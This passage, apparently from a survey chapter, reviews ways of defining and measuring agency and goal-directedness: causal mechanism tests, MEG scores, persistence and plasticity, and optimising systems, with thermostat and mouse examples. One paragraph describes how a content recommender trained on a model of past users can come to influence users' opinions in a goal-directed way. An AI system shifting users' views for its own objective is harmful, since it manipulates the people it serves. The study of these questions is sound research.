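Theorem 1 applies to ideal agents. Real mice don't always find the best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when they only come close. It also doesn't prove that only decisions respond to changes for the sake of their consequences, because Assumption 4 takes this as a premise. Kenton and colleagues say that without the full set of assumptions, the procedure still finds any decision under four weaker conditions. The model must include the utility or a variable through which the decision affects it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that would alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to it. Under these weaker conditions, though, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't.

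One of Kenton and colleagues' examples breaks assumption 1. A person and a robot have the same utility, and each makes two decisions. The person knows what they want, while the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of the shared utility to all four decision rules, so the algorithm assigns all four decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think the graph of mechanisms is right and the mistake is in the last step, where the algorithm groups decisions into agents. They hope to separate agents like these by how the decision rules depend on one another.

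In another example, the algorithm misses an agent. This agent's decision doesn't affect its own utility, but its policy affects what a second agent does, and this affects the first agent's utility. The first agent could benefit from its reputation, for example. But the assumptions don't allow agents to choose policies for their effect on other agents' policies, so the algorithm treats the first agent's decision as a chance variable.

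Sometimes it is reasonable to treat two agents as one. In *actor-critic* learning, a common way of training AI systems, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses the action with the highest prediction. The algorithms identify both components as agents. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims for a high prediction, so neither aims for the reward itself, although the whole system seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler graph with a single agent that maximises reward, and said it was accurate too.

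Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved them right for a single action. They call a simple model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if both give the same results for every intervention that can be translated from one to the other, and the single-agent graph meets this condition. They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict the outcome after changing the citizens' preferences. When the median vote decided, modelling each country as a single agent reduced the error by 89% compared with assuming that the outcome wouldn't change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it made the predictions 9% worse. On this approach, a group counts as one agent if treating it as one gives the right predictions.

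### Learning of the change

A system can't adapt to a change it can't find out about. The experimenter can usually tell people about the change, but the mouse has to learn from repeated rounds, so the experimenter must wait until its choices settle.

A policy may therefore stay the same because the system can't adapt, because it hasn't learned of the change, or because the old policy is still the best one. The experimenter can rule out the last explanation by calculating the best policy, as in the table, but may find it harder to show that the system had a fair chance to learn.

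Whether a system passes the test can depend on how long it is given to adapt. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in distinguishing creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They suggest changing mechanisms on different timescales and measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to each change. Given enough generations, a species could pass a test that each of its members fails.

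### The creation process

Kenton and colleagues discuss how the reversed heater from earlier affects the thermostat's design. A thermostat that is already installed keeps its rule, but the designer would have designed it differently had they known that the heater worked backwards. With G = −9 instead of 9, the loop gain would again be 9 and the room would settle at 19 degrees as before, provided the machine can also run in reverse.

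Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its *creation process*, the design, training or evolution that produced it. They say the same about *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. If the program's actions had different effects during training, the training would generally produce a different network, so the training process is an agent under the definition. The trained network usually has a *frozen policy*, which no longer changes, so it is generally not an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because it means simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

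Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a combined decision doesn't adapt if none of the mechanisms behind it responds to any other mechanism. The result holds for abstractions that keep all the information about the inputs to the decision and in which every change of mechanism has a counterpart in the detailed model.

The creation process can also lead a system to influence people in ways that nobody intended. Some researchers had suggested making a content recommender safer by rewarding it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The user's opinions after seeing the content would then have no effect on the reward, so the recommender would seem to have no incentive to change them. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such a model to data on past users' behavior. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would change,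 and so would the model and the policy trained on it. The policy therefore responds to how recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues take to mean that the system can be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

Including the creation process has odd consequences. Roman Leventov, in a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, says that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find it strange to count a system together with the process that made it as an agent. If a plumber chose the rock in the pipe to fit, then a wider pipe would have led to a bigger rock, so the rock together with the plumber passes the test. An identical rock that a flood washed into the pipe fails, even though both rocks will behave exactly the same way from now on.

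It seems best to treat these as separate questions. We can test a system together with its creation process to learn why it has its policy, and what would happen if somebody designed or trained it again in a different environment. But we have to test the existing thermostat alone to find out what it will do when the heater reverses. It will keep its old policy and make the room colder, even if its designer would have chosen a different policy for a reversed heater.

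### What counts as a mechanism

The algorithms must be given the list of mechanism variables from the start. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition doesn't specify how to decide which variables are mechanisms. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is before moving. This can be modelled with three ordinary variables, for the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse goes and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position of the cheese can also be treated as a mechanism, since it determines which movement leads to cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that these are essentially the same causal model, but that the algorithm finds an agent only when the model has mechanism variables.

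Kenton and colleagues require every object-level variable to have a mechanism, so a model without mechanisms is not a valid input to their algorithm. We could repair the model by adding mechanisms to its three object-level variables, but the result would still depend on whether we treat the cheese's position as a mechanism or as something the mouse observes. Suppose the mouse has an unchangeable habit of going wherever the cheese is. If the position is a mechanism, the mouse seems to change its policy every time the cheese moves. If the position is something the mouse observes, its policy is always "go towards the cheese". To test that policy, an experimenter would have to change what happens when the mouse approaches the cheese, perhaps by moving the cheese to the other side. The mouse would still go towards the cheese every time, so its policy would not have changed.

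The thermostat's policy in the heated room is similarly ambiguous. With the weaker heater, the thermostat's output rises from 9 units to about 16.4, but the rule h = 9(20 − T), which we have been treating as the policy, stays the same. Somebody else might treat each hour as a single occasion and the level of heat during that hour as the policy. That policy does change when the heater does, so the thermostat satisfies the one-sentence definition without any help from its designer.

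The full definition still doesn't count the thermostat's output as a decision. If we disconnect the heater, the output can no longer affect the room, but the output will still go up on cold days and down on warm ones, which violates condition 2 for a terminal edge. The conditions prevent at least some of the mistakes that a strange choice of mechanisms could cause, though there is no proof that they prevent them all.

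Ryan Carey objects more generally, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, that physical systems don't come with their variables already divided into mechanisms and everything else. To apply the definition to a physical system, we would need to know what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions on the world. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because of something that represents a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition clarifies how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

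Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He says the reflex and the ant inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He would like to develop a separate notion of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

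Everitt says that the division into mechanisms and other variables arises naturally when a situation repeats. The paper's example is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between several slot machines and learns from the payouts. The initial graph has separate variables for the choice and the payout in each round. The payout rates affect the first payout, which in turn affects the policy for the second round. If we leave the first round out of the graph, this chain becomes a direct arrow from the payout rates to the later policy. Merging the payout rates from both rounds into one variable, and the policies into another, then gives a mechanised model with a terminal edge from the payout rates to the policy. The mechanisms in this kind of model are whatever carries over from one round to the next.

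This is a good answer for slot machines, and it gives experimenters a practical rule for any system they can put through the same situation many times. But it doesn't always give a unique division of the variables. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis that Everitt helped to supervise, explains in more detail how to turn a model of learning over time into a model of the resulting policies. He notes that when two learners share an environment, we can treat both policies as mechanisms, or treat one as an ordinary variable in the other learner's environment. These choices can lead to different numbers of agents. He concludes that finding every possible agent would require considering every way of dividing up the variables. He also warns that a learning process can settle on a policy that doesn't optimise anything, so repetition and learning are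 not enough to show that a system has a goal.

Leventov raises a different problem: people can change their policy after a single event. Somebody who slips badly on an icy path may avoid it afterwards without finding out how often it is icy. Repetition separates mechanisms from events most clearly when policies change slowly compared with the length of a round. The faster a system learns or replans, the harder it is to tell whether it has changed its policy or followed a more complicated policy that already allowed for the event.

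MacDermott and colleagues also object that the model has to include variables for what the agents value. They think of a utility as a mental state that we attribute to a system to explain it, not as something in the world for the system to affect. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If each agent has its own utility variable, the two variables are related by logic and not by cause and effect, so an experimenter can't change one and leave the other alone. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a utility as a function of the ordinary variables.

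Any system maximises a function that gives every outcome the same value, so maximising some function is not enough to distinguish the interesting agents from everything else. An agent is *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The distinction therefore depends on the response to a changed mechanism, even without utility variables.

Everitt doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithms to list the agents in the world. When a commenter asked how many resources they would need, he answered that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly matters whether practical methods exist. After someone pointed out that the paper often mentions experiments and real systems, he said he had put this slightly too strongly. It matters to him that the experiments are possible in principle, because imagining them helps people reason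 more clearly about agents.

The actor-critic example supports him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that one could plausibly draw the system with the critic as its only agent. The standard analysis of that graph would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. One can see the mistake without running an experiment, by imagining a change in how the actor's score depends on the critic's predictions. The actor would learn to choose differently, so it must be a decision-maker too. However, the policies of the actor and the critic were clear because programmers had written them as separate components with known learning rules. With Carey's ant, people would first have to agree on what its policy is.

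## Measures of goal-directedness: prediction and recovery from perturbation

People who disagree about what an ant's policy is can still check whether a supposed goal helps predict what the ant does. Several researchers have used this idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. Others measure how reliably a system reaches some outcome after it is disturbed. Neither approach requires the experimenter to label variables as mechanisms or find a sensor, so both apply to many systems that the earlier tests can't handle. Both also give high scores to some systems that nobody would call agents.

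### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. An observer can describe a system as a *device*, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an *agent*, by naming something it optimises and working out which actions would optimise it. The observer gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability, watches the system, and uses Bayes' rule to find which kind better explains its actions.

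Their test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis was that the triangle responded only to its own last move and whatever was in the square ahead, and the agent hypothesis was that it took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The odds still favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach even by a roundabout route.

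The answer depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. An observer who considered agents that can change goals would be nearly certain that the triangle was an agent, while one who didn't would conclude that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

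They follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case. "Start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has much of an advantage. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the position on the board. But writing out its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, while its goal of winning is easy to state.

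Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't make the description any shorter, because "it goes right" is already as short as "it wants the cheese". Second, the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock that happens to fit the pipe as an agent. The grid experiments partly answer the first objection, because a goal can shorten the description of a long series of moves. The second objection is more serious, and it applies to any measure based on a system's behaviour in a single environment.

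### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how much better we can predict a policy by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To predict behaviour from a goal, we also need to know how good the system is at pursuing it. A perfect cheese-seeker would never walk away from the cheese, so a single slip would refute the hypothesis that the mouse was perfect. MEG therefore considers every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, it uses the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

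π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

where a is an action, s is the situation, U is the utility and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β rises, the best action becomes more and more likely, and a negative β favours the worst one. When there are several decisions in a row, a similar formula also takes later utility into account.

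The score of a policy π is then

MEG = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the system's decisions. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows its own policy. The logarithms are natural ones.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and each side is equally likely. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best available prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, which takes a β of log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

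0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess has a log-probability of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If a mouse always goes towards the cheese, the predicted probability of that action approaches 1 as β grows. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 trials, the first mouse's choices would typically favour the cheese-seeking hypothesis by about 47 to one, and the second mouse's by about a million to one. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score in a bigger environment needn't mean a stronger goal.

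The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If we fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, the perfect mouse would score higher when cheese was worth 2 than when it was worth 1, although the two utility functions rank everything identically. Fitting β removes the difference. As a result, the size of the mouse's influence hardly matters. A mouse that always chose the cheese's side would still score 0.69 on ice so slippery that it reached the side it chose only 51% of the time. At exactly 50%, its choice would make no difference and the score would be zero.

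If we don't know what the system might want, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. For the cheese there are only three, since a mouse can prefer having it, prefer not having it, or be indifferent. But the result depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. For instance, we could suppose that a mouse that always turns right wants to turn right. If the utility function leaves out the variable the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal. They also prove that under some conditions a policy scores at least as high for the means to a goal as for the goal itself.

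### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right one, but a cliff runs along the top row. At each step there is a 30% chance that the wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

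In the first experiment, they made the policy steadily worse by replacing more of its best moves with random ones. The score for the environment's own rewards fell from 2.4 at a randomness setting of 0.1 to 0.95 at 0.3 and 0.20 at 0.5, and was below 0.01 from 0.7 upwards. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted each policy. The score for that function fell too, from 26.1 to about 0.1, because an almost random policy doesn't seem to pursue anything.

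The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since at this setting the policy still made the best move most of the time. MEG models a competent but imperfect agent as making small mistakes more often than serious ones. The policy made random moves just as often beside the cliff as in the open, so the true rewards probably predicted it badly. The neural network could find a utility function that fitted these mistakes better.

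In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues always used an optimal policy but made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true rewards | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true rewards roughly halved, although it rose slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by the number of policies that do well. If many policies would reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. The score in the last column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves very well. An observer who knew only the policy would therefore have attributed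 a narrower goal to it than the one it was optimising. (The search for a utility function can miss the best one, which is probably why it found only 34.3 for the single square.)

### The tested environment and the sign of the score

MEG describes behaviour only in the environment where it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

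The score also doesn't distinguish between maximising a utility and minimising it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to occur by chance, and that always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always finding it. They also offer a signed version, which gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. The score for language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares performance with what a model's abilities would allow, can also be negative.

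We can see how these two properties combine by comparing a mouse that goes wherever the cheese is with one that always turns right.

| Where the cheese is | Mouse that goes to the cheese | Mouse that always turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 (it always misses) |
| On either side, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |

If the cheese is always on the right, the score can't distinguish a habit from a goal. Moving the cheese to the left helps only if we use the signed version of the score, which gives the second mouse −0.69. Placing the cheese at random also distinguishes them, because the second mouse then finds it only half the time.

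MacDermott and colleagues call this dependence on the environment the main drawback of MEG. They suggest that measuring MEG on interventional distributions, which means changing the environment and measuring again, might fix the problem. This should distinguish a true goal, which would still predict behaviour after the change, from one that only happened to fit. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test with MEG. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest, by comparing a language-model agent's moves with the best moves on grids of different sizes and obstacle densities.

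Anyone who tries it will need the signed version of the score. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse always slides to the side opposite the one it chose. A mouse that keeps choosing the cheese's side now always misses, while one that learns to choose the other side always succeeds. The unsigned score is 0.69 for both, so it would not detect the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent.

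Even without such changes, measuring MEG takes more than passive observation, because the experimenter has to be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out what each action is worth. This can be too much work in a large environment, but it doesn't disturb the system under study.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further difficulties. If there is no cheese in the maze, every policy does equally well and scores zero, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. This is true, but adding cheese would reveal the difference, which is another reason to test in more than one environment.

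Their example with two mice is harder to deal with. If both want the same piece of cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on the other's policy. An experimenter can still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment. But this is a poor model of a mouse that bluffs to change what its rival does, and the game-theoretic calculations that would account for bluffing grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues, who treat goals as explanations we attribute to a system, could accept much of this. People who agree on the variables, the utility function and the environment will still get the same score.

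### Persistence and plasticity

Defining goals by recovery from perturbation is an older idea. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace it to the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, who emphasised two features of goal-directed behaviour. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a perturbation. For example, a homing torpedo drawn off course by the noise of passing whales turns back towards its target ship once they have gone. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points, as when the torpedo finds the ship from either the south or the west.

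Sommerhoff (1950) required a system to adapt its behaviour to its target. Nagel also required an internal organisation in which some parts respond to changes in others and correct for them. In a torpedo that homes by sound, for example, the parts turn the rudder when the target ship moves and the sound arrives from a new angle. In both accounts, the experimenter perturbs the system by deflecting it or changing its starting point, then checks whether it still reaches the goal, and the result is yes or no.

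Nagel's requirement excludes a ball rolling in a bowl, which always returns to the bottom but has no parts that respond to one another. Powers excludes the ball because it has no sensor, and the two conditions will often give the same result. But Nagel's account has trouble with goals that nobody can reach. People have searched for the Holy Grail, even though no adjustment of their parts could have led them to it. Definitions based on what a system *would* do after a perturbation also face a more general problem. Tugby argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that such definitions are hard to protect from counterexamples without making them circular or trivial.

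After decades without agreement on a definition, Lee and McShea decided to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. A system that always approaches the goal scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The correction for chance matters near walls and on grids. If only one of four possible moves leads towards the goal, then R is 0.25, and a system that makes the right move half the time has a persistence of a third.

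To measure plasticity, Q, they plot path length to the goal against starting distance, fit a straight line and take Q = 1/slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1, so Q is 1. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, Q is 0.5.

The experimenter can calculate either score without perturbing the system. Lee and McShea say the nature of the perturbation is irrelevant, because what matters is whether the system heads for the goal from its current position. Persistence therefore amounts to a tendency to approach the goal from any position.

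They first measured *Escherichia coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts them was more concentrated towards one end. A bacterium swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction, and its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. They recorded positions every half second and found a persistence of about 0.04 in most of the channel, meaning that 52% of moves were in the right direction. Plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the channel.

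In the second demonstration, one person searched 40 times for a heat source under a metal plate by moving a finger along the lines of a grid. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 30 centimetres from the source, and was higher within about 10 centimetres, where the person could usually feel the heat. Some of the persistence further out came from avoiding the edges and exploring new areas rather than from sensing the goal. Plasticity was only 0.18.

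Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person, because the tasks were so different, but they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the person had the reverse. The bacterial figures are weak evidence for this. If something moves along a line in equal, independent steps, its average path to the goal is the starting distance divided by its persistence. With a persistence of 0.04, the path would be 25 times as long as the distance, which corresponds to a plasticity of 0.04, but the reported plasticity was 0.71. The calculation is only approximate here, because bacteria don't take independent steps and Lee and McShea used medians instead of averages. But much of the difference is probably due to their leaving out every bacterium that failed to reach the finishing line while the camera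 was following it.

The two scores can still diverge when steps vary in size. Lee and McShea imagine one person who nearly always moves towards a goal, but by such tiny amounts that the path is very long, and another who drifts at random most of the time but makes rare, long dashes straight at the goal.

Unlike MEG, persistence depends on direction. A bacterium that swam steadily away from the food would score −1, which Lee and McShea would treat as no persistence. They set no threshold for goal-directedness, and the experimenter must know where the goal is before starting. A ball rolling slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 on both measures, far above any bacterium. The ball isn't a counterexample, because Lee and McShea apply the scores only to systems that people already consider goal-directed, but it shows that the scores alone can't be used to find out whether something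 has a goal.

### Target sets and basins of attraction

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* by a set of target configurations and a larger set of starting configurations, called the *basin of attraction*. The system must tend to move from anywhere in the basin into the target set, even if something perturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes.

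The system here is everything involved, including the valley. In another of Flint's examples, a team of builders works in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a wall, the team rebuilds it the next day, so the chamber as a whole tends towards containing a finished house.

One of Flint's examples is a short computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program doesn't recover from every change, though Flint says it works from any number that the computer can represent. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program converges on −1.414, and if they change it to 0, it stays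 there. With Flint's step size, a guess of 100 becomes about −3,900 and then moves further away with every step. The basin of attraction is therefore limited, and even for a program this short, the only ways to find its limits are to do the algebra or to try different guesses.

Flint also gives examples that fail:

- Moving one of several billiard balls while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest, so they have no target that survives the perturbation.
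- A satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.
- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in. The target set is no smaller than the basin.
- The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that. Flint says it is at best an extremely weak optimising system.

For systems that pass, Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of perturbation the system can withstand and how large they can be. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position or speed, but not from someone putting a barrier in its way. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can recover from the barrier too, because the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint gives no formula for combining different kinds of perturbation into one score.

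He also asks how easily a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change would make a ball rolling on its own end up in another place. Flint suggests that this property is close to what people mean by an agent. Kenton and colleagues doubt that it would help them locate an agent's decisions, because changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the outcome. Flint thinks many optimising systems have no separate part that does the optimising. A person working to make money needs a liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is an optimiser is as mistaken as asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

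*Defining optimization* notes another common complaint, that definitions based on attractors include extremely simple systems, while most people are interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, excludes some of these systems by requiring a goal to be an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium, where a system can stay only with a continuing flow of energy. The test is still whether the system returns to its state after a perturbation, but the return counts only if the system meets this energy condition, and the answer is yes or no. On this view, a ball at the bottom of a bowl has no goal, nor does a cup of tea that cools to room temperature. But a candle flame passes the test, because it burns fuel constantly and recovers its shape after a draught, even though people would want to exclude it.

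In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also treat goals as attractors, but as temporary ones, and they set stricter conditions. The system must start an action in relation to the goal, compensate for perturbations on the way, and finish by recognising success or giving up. A candle flame does not meet the last condition.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery in Lenia, a simulated world in which each point on a grid is continually updated from its neighbours, and some patterns hold together and move around like creatures. The researchers perturbed these creatures by hiding part of the grid, so that nearby points had to update without information from the hidden area. To define the target set, they took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and measured how far its shape strayed from its typical form.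 A perturbed creature had recovered if its average distance from that form over five frames was back within the range found in those snapshots. Otherwise it had died or turned into something else.

The researchers placed a small hidden patch at each point of four creatures' bodies. One creature survived every patch, although some patches changed it permanently, while another died from patches almost anywhere along its front. Creatures that recovered their shape often ended up travelling in a different direction, sometimes almost backwards. Three of the four also tended to turn away from larger hidden regions around them. Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures change direction to preserve their shape, which appears to be the more fundamental goal. But the experiments establish only that shape is an attractor and direction isn't. An experimenter who had recorded only direction would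 have found little recovery, so the result depends on the choice of variable, as it does with MEG.

### Momentary and lasting disturbances

None of these measures requires the experimenter to identify a sensed variable or an action that opposes the disturbance. This makes them useful for a tree, which has no obvious sensor for its height, and for goals that a system can't sense directly. But they omit the steps of the disturbance test that exclude the cellar in warm rock. If someone warms or cools the cellar's air by a few degrees, its temperature drifts back to 19 degrees, so the cellar meets Flint's definition.

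Another difference is that the recovery measures usually involve changing the system's state once and then leaving it alone, whereas the disturbance test can sustain the disturbance. Suppose someone opens a window in the heated room until the temperature falls from 19 degrees to 15, then closes it. With the thermostat working, the room warms to 17 degrees after one minute and 18 after two. If we lock the heater at 9 units instead, the room still returns to 19 degrees, but the gap takes about 13 minutes to halve. In both cases every change in temperature after the window closes is towards 19, so persistence and plasticity are both 1.

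The disturbance test clearly separated the two rooms after a lasting change in the weather. In the same cold, one settled at 18 degrees and the other at 9. Flint's definition could distinguish them if we counted the weather as one of the perturbations and chose a narrow range around 19 degrees as the target set. Lee and McShea's scores could too, if we calculated them after the weather had changed and kept 19 degrees as the goal. In either case, the experimenter would have to decide beforehand which disturbances the system should withstand and how close to the target is close enough.

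## The same systems under every test

A thermostat with a fixed rule compensates for some changes to its room and makes the effects of others worse. Whether it counts as pursuing a goal depends on which change an experimenter makes and whether they then look at the temperature or the rule. We can work out both the temperature and the rule for a weaker heater and for a reversed one. The numbers for the room are calculated from its two equations rather than measured.

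### The weaker heater and the reversed heater

The outdoor temperature is 10 degrees, and the room starts at 19 with the heater putting out 9 units. If the heater's effect k drops from 1 to 0.5, those 9 units warm the room by 4.5 degrees instead of 9. The room would cool to 14.5 degrees if the output stayed fixed, but the thermostat raises the output to about 16.4 units, so the room cools only to 18.2.

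In general, if the heater's effect changes from k to k′ while the output is h₀, the temperature changes by

(k′ − k)h₀ / (1 + k′G) = −4.5/5.5 ≈ −0.8.

The numerator is the change that would occur if the output were fixed. The denominator is the factor by which feedback reduces any disturbance, calculated for the weaker heater. A cold spell of 4.5 degrees would cool a room that already had the weaker heater by exactly the same amount.

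An experimenter who treated the loss of heating power as a disturbance would pass the thermostat, because the room cools by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. An experimenter looking for a new policy would fail it, because the rule is still h = 9(20 − T). Both are right, because the rule limits the cooling without changing. It can do this because the heat depends on the room's temperature and not on any assumption about the heater.

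The rule assumes that more output makes the room warmer. With the reversed heater (k = −1), more output makes it colder. Suppose the machine can put out anything from 0 to 18 units. The thermostat raises the output to the maximum within two minutes, and the room then cools towards 10 − 18 = −8 degrees. If the thermostat did not respond at all, the room would cool only to 1 degree with the output fixed at 9 units, and only to 10 degrees with the machine off.

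The room ends up at −8 degrees whatever temperature it starts at. Above 20 degrees the thermostat keeps the machine off, so the room drifts down towards the outdoor temperature, and the machine starts as soon as the room falls below 20. The room is therefore still an optimising system by Flint's definition, with a target of −8 degrees. Lee and McShea's persistence score would be 1 for a goal of −8 degrees and, at least for a room between −8 and 20, −1 for a goal of 20. Someone who looked only for a state the room returns to would find −8 degrees, which is the opposite of what anyone wanted from the thermostat.

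To calculate MEG, we need a version of the thermostat with separate choices. Suppose the room is at either 17 or 23 degrees, equally often. The thermostat switches the machine on if the room is below 20 and leaves it off otherwise. Switching it on changes the temperature by three degrees, and the utility is minus the number of degrees between the room's final temperature and 20.

| Room before | Thermostat's choice | Result with the normal heater | Result with the reversed heater |
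|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | on | 20 (off would give 17) | 14 (off would give 17) |
| 23 | off | 23 (on would give 26) | 23 (on would give 20) |

With the normal heater, the thermostat always makes the better choice, so it gets the highest possible score, log 2 (about 0.69). With the reversed heater, it always makes the worse choice but still scores log 2, because MacDermott and colleagues' unsigned score is the same for the worst policy as for the best. Reversing the heater lowers the signed score from 0.69 to −0.69. Both scores stay at 0.69 with a weaker heater that adds 1.5 degrees instead of three.

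A reversal can reduce the thermostat's score to zero. If the warmer room started at 20 degrees instead of 23, leaving the machine off would be the better choice there with either heater. After the reversal, the thermostat would be wrong in the cold room and right in the warm one, and the two results would cancel.

### Eight systems, four tests

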